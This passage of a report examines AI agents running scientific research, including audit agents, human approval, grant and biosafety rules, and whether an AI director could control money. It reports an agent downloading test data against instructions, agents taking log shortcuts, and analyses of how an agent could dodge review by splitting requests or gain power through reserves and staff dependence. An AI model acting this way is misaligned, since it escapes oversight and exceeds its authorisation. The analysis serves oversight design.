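- $3,000 for model usage, plus credit for GPUs
- a virtual computer with access to the open web
- subagents, and several AI tools for reviewing its drafts.

The agents managed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite.

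The original authors then graded the papers as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The paper on personas received 2 and the paper on tables received 1. Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside the model could work after a few had failed. Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have been grounds for the conference to reject them without review.

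The agents were particularly bad at deciding when to stop. The persona agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on one approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious idea within ten hours, based on tests too small to refute it. They then stuck with weaker ideas to the end, although their own reviews kept recommending rejection. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, despite instructions that encouraged them to use it. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) also warns that agents don't always account for a project's intended length or the available compute, and recommends that people control compute use through approval gates.

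A fixed minimum commitment like Station's might have saved some good ideas, but it could also have prolonged bad ones, so someone still has to judge whether a failed test means the idea is wrong or the test was too weak.

The study covers only two projects. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. They had also spent months on the questions, while the agents had six days. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different set-up failed in much the same way, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models. The experiment shows that the agents made these decisions badly, but because no person stepped in to redirect the research in any of the runs, it doesn't show how much a few hours of a scientist's time would have helped.

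An expert could also have told the agents which of the AI reviewers' criticisms to act on. Over fifteen rounds of the agents' own reviews, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But they listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed better experiments. Both papers deserved rejection, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work.

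### Finding errors with an audit agent

DiscoveryAgent's audit agents have a narrower job, which is mainly to check whether a claim matches the record of what the system did. Queen and colleagues first tested them without people. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's work on variable stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent to find the altered ones. They repeated this with five different selections. The score was

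$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of flagged claims that the team had altered, and *R* is the share of altered claims that the agent flagged. The strongest auditor averaged 0.965. When it had only the report and not the research record, its average fell to 0.268.

How the record was organised also mattered. Auditors did worse with the records of Kosmos and of an ordinary coding agent. In one case, the team had removed a warning that the coding agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was still in the files but was spread across several experiments, and all three auditors missed it.

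In a second study, people spent up to an hour looking for planted errors in an AI-written paper. Queen and colleagues report that scientists with an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those reviewing manually. Each group had only four people. They found an average of 3.5 planted errors each with the agent and 0.25 without it, which is 14 finds in total against one. One more find in the manual group would have halved the ratio to seven. The audit agent very probably helped, but the 14-fold figure is far too uncertain to rely on.

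The group with audit agents also had the system's full research records, while the other group had only the paper and the code, so the study can't separate the benefit of the agent from that of the records. The planted errors misrepresented results in the code or logs, the kind of mistake an audit agent is best placed to find. Of the 33 problems the audit group reported, 19 matched no planted error. Some may have been real mistakes and others false alarms, so a scientist would still have had to sort them.

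Audit agents also found that the autonomous version of DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data during the protein project, against its instructions. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The team then restored the system to the end of round 5, tightened its restrictions and reran the later rounds.

### Reserving the mission for people

In *Agentic Laboratories of the Future* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Le Cong of Stanford University and his co-authors argue for "human-in-the-lead" research. Scientists would frame the objectives, set the constraints, interpret surprising results, decide when the system is optimising the wrong thing, and govern the risks. Agents would handle routine planning, execution, monitoring and record-keeping, and refer ambiguous or high-consequence decisions to a person.

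Scientists can still choose the question, decide how to measure success, and have the final say on when to stop and what to claim. Agents then decide much of the method and usually choose the next experiment. The argument for this division is that scientists know a lot that they rarely write down, such as which questions are worth asking and roughly how the system they study works. Agents can't use this knowledge unless someone records it. Experiments are also expensive and often go wrong in ways that a fixed plan doesn't cover.

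In an interview with GEN, a biotechnology magazine, Cong compares the arrangement to a self-driving car, where people should choose the destination but don't always need to drive. He also suggests telling agents to get human approval for any action not explicitly stated in the protocol. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, but puts more emphasis on instruments that report evidence a machine can check.

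Cong co-founded LabOS, which the preprint presents as a step towards such laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Even so, much of the proposal fits the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the engineering well but were poor at stopping and at drawing conclusions. It is less clear that agents should choose the next experiment. Anthropic's models usually did worse than a researcher who was already on the right track, and the scientist who steered the protein project may have improved the result. Agents can reasonably choose the next setting to try within a hypothesis, but it seems worth leaving the choice of the next hypothesis to scientists.

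### Approving work without following it

A weakness of the comparison with a car is that a passenger can usually see that the car has arrived at the wrong place, but a scientist who sets a mission and later receives a finished paper may not notice that the answer is wrong. Scientists who can't follow the work can only approve it blindly, so keeping the final decision gives them very little control.

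*Agentic Laboratories of the Future* concedes that an agent can't reliably refer a problem to a person when it doesn't recognise that it has gone off track. Cong and his co-authors also worry about training, because students learn judgement partly by doing routine experiments. If agents take over that work, fewer people may later be able to set a good mission or tell when a system is failing. Luthra and colleagues, whose agents ran the X-ray experiments at NSLS-II, argue that scientists need to keep track of the experimental context and understand what evidence would validate an agent's actions.

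Audits partly address this objection. No scientist has time to read tens of thousands of lines of code before each decision, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents' detailed logs may become illegible even to experts. An audit agent can find the relevant line and explain it, but the scientist then relies on one AI's account of another's work and needs to know enough to challenge it. In one session of the error-finding study, an audit agent reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after a participant pointed to a figure that suggested otherwise. Someone who couldn't interpret the figure would probably have accepted the false alarm.

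An audit is also limited to what the record contains. If someone mixes up two samples or a cell culture becomes contaminated, the logs may still look normal. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, makes the related point that a successful software run doesn't by itself confirm a scientific result.

An accurate record does not mean that the research was good. Kirgis and colleagues checked their agents' logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents had supplied code to reproduce every result. An audit that only compared the reported numbers with the records would have found little wrong with either paper. The graders had spent months working on the same questions, so they saw that the experiments were badly chosen.

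A scientist can stay familiar with a project without supervising every step. The astronomer who worked with DiscoveryAgent had 15 breaks between rounds to inspect the results of 190 models, discuss them with colleagues and choose what to try next. According to Queen and colleagues, leaving the system alone during each round reduced the fatigue of constant approvals. The breaks take some expert time in every round, and the project pauses while the scientist thinks. But the scientist reads the results while there is still time to change the project, and is much better able to judge the final claims.

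## Duties that funding and safety rules give to a named person

A scientist who let an AI system make every planning decision would still be responsible for the project. Funders pay people and organisations, safety committees deal with a named investigator, and journals hold authors accountable for what they publish. Most of these rules don't mention AI, but they limit it by requiring things that only a person can provide, such as a legally binding signature or physical presence in the building.

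### ARIA's AI Scientist programme

The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, pays for projects in which AI systems are supposed to do most of the research. ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025) offered each project up to £500,000, including tax, for up to nine months. Applicants needed a working system and had to propose a base problem they were confident it could solve and a harder extension problem it might not be able to solve.

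ARIA originally planned to spend up to £3 million on five or six projects. ARIA's *AI in Science* reports that the agency received 245 applications, its largest response to any call, and doubled the budget to £6 million to fund 12 projects, or about one application in 20.

ARIA's *AI Scientist* funding page allowed people to choose the initial research direction and carry out parts of the experiments by hand, but required the AI to produce most of the hypotheses and design the later experiments. The final report had to state clearly what any human had done, and ARIA planned to visit each team once to verify that the AI system was doing the work.

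ARIA signs a contract with one lead organisation, and any partners become its subcontractors. Individuals without an institution could also apply. An AI system could write the proposal, but the call had no provision for an AI to hold the contract. ARIA names at least one person for 11 of the 12 projects on its list. For example, King's College London received £500,000 for a laboratory that turns by-products of food production into protein, and the engineer Miao Guo leads the team.

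The contracts have a fixed price. ARIA pays within 30 days of the team completing all the deliverables, though it was open to paying for each one separately. It wants evidence of the work even if an experiment fails, but doesn't require an external audit. Because ARIA doesn't reimburse individual expenses, a team could apparently let its AI divide the laboratory budget between experiments without asking ARIA about each change. The team's organisation would bear the cost if the AI spent too much.

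The notice on Find a Tender (2025), the UK government's procurement site, gave 30 September 2026 as the estimated end date for the contracts. In late November, ARIA's *AI in Science* and its news page, *Insights*, listed no results from the projects. Antony Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, told Decoding Science that the agency would publish a high-level synthesis but not detailed results for each team. Outsiders may therefore never learn how much human help each system needed.

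ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a group of agents that tries to discover made-up scientific laws in five simulated worlds, each with about five laws. One agent, the Director, chooses which hypothesis to test and when to stop. At best, Albert running on GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, but no more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of relying on new experiments, a shortcut that a statement of what humans did would not reveal.

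### When a PI leaves a US federal grant

ARIA checks that people aren't secretly doing the AI's work. The rules for US federal grants, called the Uniform Guidance (2 CFR 200), cover cases where the scientist whom the government agreed to fund stops working on the project. The grant recipient is usually a university, which employs the principal investigator (PI).

According to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the recipient needs written approval in advance for several kinds of change:

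- a change in the scope or objective of the project, even if the budget stays the same
- a change in key personnel whom the award identifies by name or position
- the PI's disengagement from the project for more than three months
- a 25% reduction in the time and effort the PI devotes to it.

OpenGrants' *When do you need prior approval to change a grant?* explains that the 25% threshold applies over the whole award period. A PI who promised eight hours a week would need approval to cut the average to six.

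The rule doesn't mention AI, and it covers how much the PI works, regardless of who makes the decisions. A PI who saves two hours a week by delegating the planning to an AI research director would need approval, even if the science improved. A PI who delegates just as much but spends the full eight hours on other parts of the project would not need approval under this rule. Replacing a named postdoctoral researcher with an AI agent would probably count as a change in key personnel.

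An AI also couldn't easily take the PI's place in these rules. The Department of Defense's award terms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, refer to a reduction in "his or her time". An AI system could run all day on two projects at once, so a limit on its hours would mean little.

### Who approves budget changes

A university can generally move money between categories of direct cost, such as staff and supplies, without asking the government. The funding agency may restrict this on larger awards once the transfers add up to more than 10% of the budget. Some changes need approval whatever the amount. OpenGrants notes that these include handing substantive parts of the research to another organisation and asking for more federal money.

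The university decides who may approve a transfer internally, and often leaves small ones to the PI. When a change needs federal approval, an official with authority to sign for the university submits the request. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, only the grants management officer can approve the request, so a programme scientist's agreement is not enough.

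The university and the principal investigator (PI) can allocate money within a federal award, and the agency keeps the authority to increase it. The Uniform Guidance doesn't specifically prohibit a PI from following an AI's advice on every purchase, but under the same rules the university is still responsible for whether the spending was allowable.

### NIH and NSF rules on investigators

NIH defines a PI as an individual whom the applicant organisation designates to have the authority and responsibility to direct the project. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of basic science, has a similar definition. Neither definition mentions AI, and neither agency is known to have ruled directly on whether an AI system could be an investigator.

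In practice, an AI system almost certainly can't be a named investigator. "Individual" normally means a human being, and a US appeals court read the word that way in 2022 when it ruled that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law. Investigators must also disclose their other funding and certify that they don't belong to a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, requirements that make sense only for people.

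In 2025, NIH announced that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas, and it limited each principal investigator to six applications a year. NSF encourages applicants to say how they used generative AI and holds them responsible for the accuracy of their applications. ARIA, by contrast, welcomed proposals written by AI systems.

These policies do not make clear how much a PI must do, once a project begins, to count as directing it. An AI system could suggest most of the experiments on an NIH grant while the PI still directed the project. If the PI did so little that someone else was really directing it, a progress report would not necessarily show this.

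### Recombinant DNA and select agents

Biosafety rules give the PI more specific duties. The *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* cover research with DNA or RNA that scientists have combined or made artificially. An institution that receives NIH money for such research must follow them in all its projects of this kind, whoever funds them. The PI has to:

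- work out which safety category an experiment belongs to, and wait for approval from the institutional biosafety committee where the category requires it
- train the laboratory's staff and supervise their safety
- correct mistakes and conditions that could release the material
- report significant accidents and violations, generally within 30 days.

The committee has at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution. NIH began modernising its biosafety oversight in 2025, so the details may change.

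An AI system could help with much of this by drafting the committee's forms, spotting a planned experiment that falls outside the approval, or detecting from sensor data that a freezer is failing. It can't take over the PI's responsibility for the staff, and a camera feed is a poor substitute for someone who knows how the technicians actually work.

The rules are stricter for select agents, which are dangerous pathogens and toxins on a government list, such as the anthrax bacterium and ricin. A laboratory that holds them must usually register with the government and name a responsible official, who has the authority to make sure that it follows the rules. The official must pass a government security risk assessment, as must everyone else with access to the agents. The official must also be physically present at the site, and contact by telephone or video is not enough, so remote software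 can't meet this requirement.

Prior approval is especially hard in a closed loop, because the committee has to approve experiments that the AI has not yet designed. A sensible solution is for the committee to approve a range of organisms, genes and procedures, much as the Toronto researcher approved limits for a whole campaign. The laboratory could enforce the range with fixed software checks like Ginkgo's validation schema, and a person would have to ask the committee to approve anything outside it.

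### Studies on people and animals

Federally funded research on people normally needs approval from an institutional review board, though a few low-risk studies are exempt. The board must have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one from outside the institution. It weighs the risks to participants against the benefits and checks how the investigators will obtain consent. The investigators can't change an approved study without the board's approval, except to remove an immediate danger to participants.

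The Food and Drug Administration requires investigators in drug trials to sign a commitment to conduct or supervise the trial personally. An AI could plan the trial and analyse the data, but the investigator would break that commitment if nobody competent supervised the treatment of patients.

An institutional animal care and use committee reviews research on animals. At NIH-funded institutions, it must have at least five members, including a veterinarian. The committee examines the procedures, the number of animals, pain relief and whether the researchers have considered alternatives, and it can suspend a project. Separate federal regulations define the principal investigator of an animal study as an employee of the research facility or another person associated with it.

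These rules let an AI system propose a study, as Wehr and colleagues' system did for research on visual memory, but they require people to accept responsibility for the study before it affects anyone. Ethics approval covers only the study that the committee reviewed, so if an AI adds a treatment group or doubles the dose, the committee considers it a new study.

### Who the customer is when an agent places an order

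Suppliers of synthetic DNA check the sequence and the buyer, because some sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In voluntary guidance issued in 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services asked suppliers to verify who is ordering the DNA and who will use it. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise the separate screening rules for federally funded buyers.

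The guidance treats customers as individuals or organisations. An AI agent that orders DNA through a university's account is therefore acting for the university, which remains the customer. The end user is the scientist or laboratory that will work with the DNA. Similarly, the customer in a cloud laboratory's contract is the account holder, who agrees to the terms and pays the bill, even if an agent wrote every protocol.

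This settles who is legally responsible, but a supplier also needs to know whether the order makes sense. If its staff ask what a sequence is for, the answer should come from a scientist who understands the experiment and whose identity the supplier has verified. An AI agent could draft a detailed answer within seconds, but the supplier would then be relying on an explanation for which nobody has taken responsibility. A university could require every order from an agent to name that scientist, which would add very little delay to routine purchases.

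### Authorship

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. An author must meet all four of its criteria:

1. contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to obtaining or interpreting the data
2. draft the paper or revise it critically
3. approve the final version
4. agree to be accountable for the work, and to help resolve questions about its accuracy or integrity.

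AI systems do the kind of work that the first two criteria describe. But the committee tells journals not to list AI systems as authors, because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. It also requires authors to disclose their use of AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, takes the same position and adds that AI tools can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

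GPT-5 designed 480 plates in Ginkgo's laboratory, but the paper's 52 authors were all people. The rules are awkward in such cases because whoever made most of the scientific decisions may get no formal credit. However, authorship also identifies whom readers can contact about an error and who may be investigated for misconduct. An AI system can help find the error, but it has no career or reputation at stake as a scientist does.

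Some events that invite AI-led research handle credit differently. The AI for Science workshop's *AI Scientist Competition* asks teams to describe where people oversee the system and how the team records credit for human collaborators. The competition is for two-page proposals, and its rules do not affect what journals accept.

### Moving $40,000 from sequencing to an animal study

Suppose a university has an NIH award of $500,000 a year to sequence tumour samples. Its AI research director finds a gene that seems to slow tumour growth. The director proposes to cancel $40,000 of sequencing and test the gene in mice, which were not part of the original project.

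The transfer is 8% of the budget, below the 10% at which an agency may restrict transfers. NIH may treat a change in one budget category as a sign of a change in scope if it exceeds 25% of the total costs awarded, which is $125,000 here. The amount alone would therefore probably not require NIH's approval, but adding live animals to a project that had none normally would.

| Step | What the AI could prepare | Who must decide or act |
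|---|---|---|
| Scientific case | the evidence, the design and a comparison with further sequencing | the PI |
| Budget | a revised budget and a check against the award terms | the PI and the university's grants office |
| Request to NIH | a draft of the request | an authorised university official signs it, and NIH's grants management officer approves it |
| Animal protocol | a draft, a search for alternatives and a calculation of how many mice are needed | the PI submits it, and the animal committee approves it |
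| Biosafety registration, if the mice or their treatment involve recombinant DNA | a draft and a proposed safety category | the PI submits it, and the biosafety committee approves it where required |
| Purchases | quotations and a draft order | a person with purchasing authority |
| Experiment | a schedule and an analysis of the results | trained staff handle the mice, with a veterinarian available |
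| Financial report | a draft | an authorised official certifies it |

The AI could prepare nearly all the documents in a day, but the reviews might take weeks. It should not cancel the sequencing until the reviews are complete, because a refusal could leave the project with neither experiment.

If the original award had included mice, and the committee had already approved this procedure and enough animals, the PI and the grants office could probably have made the same transfer without asking anyone else. The new risk to animals caused the delay, so giving the AI its own $40,000 would not have prevented the delay.

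Approval delays might also influence what an AI director proposes. A system scored on quick results could learn to prefer computer simulations and cell cultures to animal studies. This would often be good for the animals, but it would be bad science if only an animal study could answer the question. The PI should ask which experiments the AI rejected because approval would take too long.

### What a signature can ensure

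An official who signs a federal financial report certifies that it is true, complete and accurate to the best of their knowledge, and may face penalties for a false statement. This gives them a reason to read the report, but they may still lack the time or expertise to understand it.

A PI who spends eight hours a week on a project and approves 60 of an AI system's decisions in that time has an average of at most eight minutes for each. That might be enough to review a repeat of last week's experiment, but not a new animal protocol. Committees can have the same problem if AI systems send them many more applications and nobody adds members. Well-written applications may make review harder, because reviewers can't use clumsy writing as a sign of careless thinking.

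He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Person Laboratory Should Be a First-Class Unit of Evaluation*, a position paper that has not been peer reviewed, propose a way to make responsibility more demanding. They define a one-person laboratory as a closed-loop research system, built from AI agents and tools, for which one human is responsible. They argue that in such a laboratory the amount of work one person can direct grows faster than the ability to verify it. A claim should therefore pass five tests before release:

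$$\text{Req}=1,\quad \text{Evid}\ge\alpha,\quad \text{Replay}\ge\beta,\quad \text{Disc}=1,\quad \text{Gate}=1$$

- *Req* is 1 if the claim comes with all the required records, including failed attempts and the budget.
- *Evid* is the share of the required checks that the claim passes.
- *Replay* is the share of repeat runs that give a result within a set distance, δ, of the reported one.
- *Disc* is 1 if the laboratory has disclosed human interventions, outside resources and unresolved problems.
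- *Gate* is 1 if the laboratory's governance process approves the release.

For example, suppose a laboratory reports an accuracy of 90%, sets δ at one percentage point, and gets 90.4%, 89.5%, 90.1%, 87% and 90.8% in five repeat runs. Four of the five are within δ of 90%, so *Replay* is 0.8. If β is 0.9, the laboratory has to withhold the claim, even if the person in charge is willing to sign it.

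He and colleagues describe α, β and δ as placeholders, so someone still has to choose the thresholds and could set them too low. Repeating a run also tests only whether the result is stable, and a badly designed experiment can produce the same misleading result every time. The paper limits its proposal to research done entirely in software, where repeats are fairly cheap. Repeating the mouse study five times would cost another $200,000 and many more animals, so the PI and the committee have to examine its design carefully before it begins.

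## Whether an AI director needs money and allocation rights of its own

The rules on grants, safety and authorship make a person or an institution responsible for research, but they leave open how much of the research money an AI system may control. A university could let its AI research director choose every purchase and still sign the financial report itself. It could also let the AI keep unspent money, sell instrument time it no longer needs, and build up a reserve for later projects.

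Tomašev and colleagues make the most detailed case for this wider authority in a September 2026 Google DeepMind paper that proposes an economy of AI agents and human scientists. They present the proposal as their personal views, not company policy.

### A market for experiments

The proposal's premise is that science is limited by testing rather than by ideas, so producing ideas faster would only lengthen the queue for laboratory tests. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that peer review and other existing ways of dividing resources can keep up. They also want agents to consider the cost of an idea before pursuing it, and to test it first on a computer, then in a small experiment, and at full scale only if the earlier results justify the expense.

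Money can't speed up every test. A treatment for a chronic disease takes years to evaluate, a drought-resistant crop needs at least one growing season, and clinical trials need volunteers. In these fields a market could decide whose experiment goes first, but a richer agent couldn't make its experiment run much faster.

Where laboratories can sell their capacity, agents would bid for it. Auctioning each resource separately causes problems because most experiments need several at once. Suppose an AI system would pay up to 100 credits for a spectrometer session and a rare chemical together, but has no use for either alone. Another agent offers 60 for the session, and a third offers 50 for the chemical. The first system might pay just over 60 for the session, then find that the chemical costs more than 50. It must either spend more than 110 credits on an experiment worth 100 or waste what it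 paid for the session.

Economists call this the exposure problem. The paper's solution is a combinatorial auction, where an agent can make one offer for a whole package. The seller would compare the first AI's offer of 100 for the package with the other two agents' separate offers, which total 110, and sell to those two. The first AI would lose the auction, but it wouldn't lose any money. These auctions quickly become complicated, because ten resources can form 1,023 different packages.

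The agents might pay in credits backed by compute, each representing a standard amount of computing power or energy. Tomašev and colleagues argue that ordinary money is too slow for large numbers of tiny payments, and that the prices of most digital currencies change too much for long-term planning. They say the idea still needs testing. The safety drawback is that an AI could earn credits by testing enzymes and spend them on training an unrelated model.

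A market would also tend to neglect basic research, which may take decades to pay off. The paper therefore suggests that governments set aside computing clusters for it. Software would allocate quotas at machine speed and call in a person depending on the size of the request and the software's confidence in its evaluation. The rule for calling in a person would have to cover an agent's total use. If people reviewed only individual requests above 1,000 GPU-hours, an agent that wanted 10,000 could avoid review by making eleven smaller requests.

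An AI that developed a treatment for a neglected disease could earn a voucher for priority access to these clusters, then use it or trade it for something else. The voucher would give the AI some authority to increase its own resources by turning success in one project into compute for another.

### Stakes that an institution can lose

The proposal relies partly on financial penalties to keep agents honest. An institution that wanted to sell data from a failed experiment would have to lock up a sum of money, called a stake, and could lose it if an audit found the data were fake. If agents colluded to approve each other's results, they would lose their permissions and their institution would lose its stake.

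How large the stake must be depends on how often audits catch cheating. Suppose a fake result earns *G* dollars if nobody notices and nothing if an audit exposes it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating loses money on average only if the stake *S* satisfies

$$S>\frac{(1-p)\,G}{p}$$

If a fake result earns $2,000 and audits catch one in ten, the stake has to exceed $18,000 for cheating to lose money on average. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that stakes favour institutions that can afford to lock up money for a long time. The stake also belongs to the institution, so it mainly gives people a reason to supervise their agents. It deters an AI directly only if the AI's objective includes the institution's loss.

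Software also can't verify that a laboratory ran an experiment. The paper suggests instruments that digitally sign each measurement, with extra checks in case someone tampers with a sensor.

Nobody has tested the complete design, though some of its parts exist elsewhere. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration already issues priority review vouchers to drug companies. But the paper contains no trial in which AI agents bid for laboratory time, and so no evidence that they would choose better experiments than scientists with the same budget.

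### Limits within the same proposal

The paper's later sections are more cautious than its chapters on markets. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that agents doing research on AI itself work in strict sandboxes, without web access or the ability to acquire compute independently. They worry that such agents could repeatedly improve themselves and drift away from their safety constraints.

The paper treats AI research as a special case, but a currency backed by compute makes that separation hard to maintain. A chemistry agent with enough credits could buy compute, the resource that the paper would withhold from an AI research agent. Separate credits for chemistry and for compute would solve this but lose much of the convenience of a single currency.

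For biological work, an independent AI overseer would screen each DNA sequence that an agent sent to a cloud laboratory. If the predicted risk was too high, the overseer would cancel the order and alert people at the institution. The paper also says that AI systems need limits on their permissions to experiment in the real world.

The human scientist may become a principal who underwrites the work of AI delegates. Institutions would still allocate physical resources, set constraints and accept legal liability. The auctions would depart less from present practice than they might seem to, since a university could own the account and let its AI bid within limits.

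A market could therefore be useful without giving AI systems money of their own. Its main advantage is comparing requests from laboratories that know nothing about each other, which no single PI can do. Credits that expire at the end of the month would also serve this purpose, so the right to save and trade them needs a separate justification.

### Three ways to fund the same program

Suppose a university has $15,000 a month for an AI research director to spend on finding an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic. It could provide the money in three ways:

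- **Approval gate:** The AI proposes each experiment, a scientist approves it, and the university pays.
- **Expiring allowance:** The AI can spend up to $15,000 a month on listed assays, reagents and instrument time without approval of each item. Unspent money returns to the university.
- **Money to save and trade:** The AI receives $15,000 in credits each month. It can keep what it doesn't spend, sell time it has booked, and buy anything on the market.

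| | Approval gate | Expiring allowance | Money to save and trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can increase the total | the university | the university | the university, or the AI by trading |
| A surprising result on a Friday night | waits for a scientist | the AI can run any listed test | the AI can run any test it can buy |
| A month with little spending | the university keeps the money | the university gets the money back | the AI builds up a reserve |
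| Main weakness | uses a lot of reviewers' time | encourages spending before the deadline | the reserve can pay for unrelated work |

An approval gate also gives the AI little reason to be selective, as with GPT-5's reagent requests at Ginkgo. With an allowance, buying one reagent leaves less money for others. Budget-aware agents such as PrimeScientist can already adapt to what remains of a fixed budget, and they don't need the right to increase it.

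An AI with $4,000 of its allowance left on the last day of the month might spend it on assays that are barely worth doing rather than lose it. To discourage this, the university could let the AI carry over a small, capped amount or reward it for returning money.

The best argument for letting an AI save money is that some experiments cost more than a month's allowance. An AI with its own reserve could save for three months and pay for a $40,000 experiment without asking anyone, while one with only an allowance would need a person's approval. But an experiment that uses nearly half of a six-month budget changes the whole program, so a scientist should probably review it anyway.

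The university could also allow a more limited form of trading, in which the AI could swap a microscope session for an equally expensive sequencing run, as long as both were on the list and neither could be exchanged for cash. The AI could then decide how to allocate what it had, but couldn't turn it into resources for other purposes.

### Applying the power penalty to each grant

The attainable utility penalty compares taking an action, here accepting one of the three grants, with doing nothing. The table gives illustrative values for four goals, from 0 (the AI can make no progress) to 1 (it can achieve the goal fully). Without a grant, every value is 0.

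| Goal | Approval gate | Expiring allowance | Money to save and trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned assay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unplanned assay | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated model training | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Outside contractor | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Mean change** | **0.25** | **0.30** | **0.90** |

The last row is a simplified penalty:

$$P=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big|Q_i(\text{accept})-Q_i(\text{do nothing})\big|$$

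*Q*ᵢ is the value for goal *i*. The usual scale is zero here because the AI can achieve nothing without a grant. Turner and colleagues also let designers use the penalty for some mild action as the scale, but a plain mean is enough to compare three grants.

The order looks right, since money that the AI can save and trade adds far more to its power than an allowance or an approval gate does. But the penalty also includes work that the university wants done. The planned assay adds 0.25 to every total, which is the whole penalty for the approval gate and five-sixths of the penalty for the allowance.

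Excluding the planned assay, but still dividing by four, gives 0, 0.05 and 0.65. These numbers better indicate how much extra power each grant gives. But calculating them requires someone to specify the planned work in advance, which gets harder as results change the plan.

The choice of grant also depends on the penalty's weight, λ. Suppose more freedom makes the research more productive, so that it earns a reward of 1.0 with the approval gate, 1.1 with the allowance and 1.3 with money to save and trade. Subtracting λ times the original penalties gives these results:

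- With λ below 1/3, the AI scores highest with money to save and trade.
- With λ between 1/3 and 2, it scores highest with the allowance.
- With λ between 2 and 4, it scores highest with the approval gate.
- With λ above 4, it scores highest by refusing all three.

Different rewards would change these thresholds. Whoever sets λ decides how much research to give up to avoid a given increase in the AI's power.

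Designers normally fix λ in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting it while the system runs, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This could work well for unauthorised purchases, which an accountant can find and count. The method is harder to apply to a gradual loss of human control, which people may not recognise as undesirable when it happens.

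### Offers that stay open and money that arrives anyway

The baseline of zero assumes that the offer lapses if the AI does nothing. If the offer stays open, an AI that does nothing today can accept tomorrow and loses very little by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the penalty for accepting money to save and trade then falls from 0.90 to 0.009.

The same weakness made the one-step version of the method fail the off-switch test. In an example from Turner and colleagues, disabling the switch now gets a penalty of 1 when only the next step is compared. At the discount rate used in their tests, the penalty would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down. They suggest comparing longer sequences of action and inaction, but this helps only if the opportunity closes within that time.

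If the university automatically deposits $15,000 every month, the penalty is zero however large the reserve becomes, because the AI would receive the money even if it did nothing. An expiry date limits the reserve directly and doesn't depend on how anyone calculates power.

### Influence through dependence

The low score for the approval gate depends on people turning down experiments outside the plan. If they are busy, trust the AI, and approve 95% of its unplanned assays without reading the details, the value for that goal is about 0.95, which raises the mean to 0.49. An approval gate can therefore give an AI more power than a strict allowance if people approve requests without checking them.

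An AI director can also gain influence without owning anything. After a laboratory has followed its good recommendations for two years, the scientists there may no longer know the project well enough to plan an experiment themselves. They could still refuse the AI's next proposal, but refusing might stop the program, so the AI could get much of what it asked for.

A perfect calculation of attainable value would include what people were likely to agree to, which would require an accurate model of how the staff would respond to requests the AI had never made. Each good recommendation also changes the staff's behaviour only slightly, so the penalty at any one step may be too small to notice. Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn that heavy reliance on AI could erode the expertise of the people meant to oversee it.

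Laboratories can check for this more directly by having scientists plan one round in ten without the AI, and by recording how often scientists reject or change the AI's proposals. A rejection rate near zero might mean that the proposals are excellent, so including a few deliberately flawed ones would help show whether scientists catch them.

### The argument from speed

The most practical argument for giving an AI its own money is that human approvals are slow. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, two of them spent on approvals. If AI does the other eight days' work ten times faster, the cycle takes 2.8 days (0.8 for the work and two for approvals). That is only about 3.6 times faster, and approvals now take up 71% of the cycle instead of 20%.

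If *a* is the share of the original cycle that approvals take, *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes, and one approval covers *k* experiments, then

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{a}{k}+\dfrac{1-a}{s}}$$

With *a* at 0.2 and *s* at 10, the results are:

| Approval arrangement | Average days per experiment | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| one experiment at a time | 2.8 | 3.6 times |
| five at a time | 1.2 | 8.3 times |
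| ten at a time | 1.0 | 10 times |
| no approvals | 0.8 | 12.5 times |

Approving ten experiments at once therefore keeps 80% of the speed the laboratory would have with no approvals. An expiring allowance can be just as fast. If nine experiments in ten are on the list and the tenth needs its own two-day approval, the average is also one day per experiment. The AI doesn't need money it can save or trade in either case.

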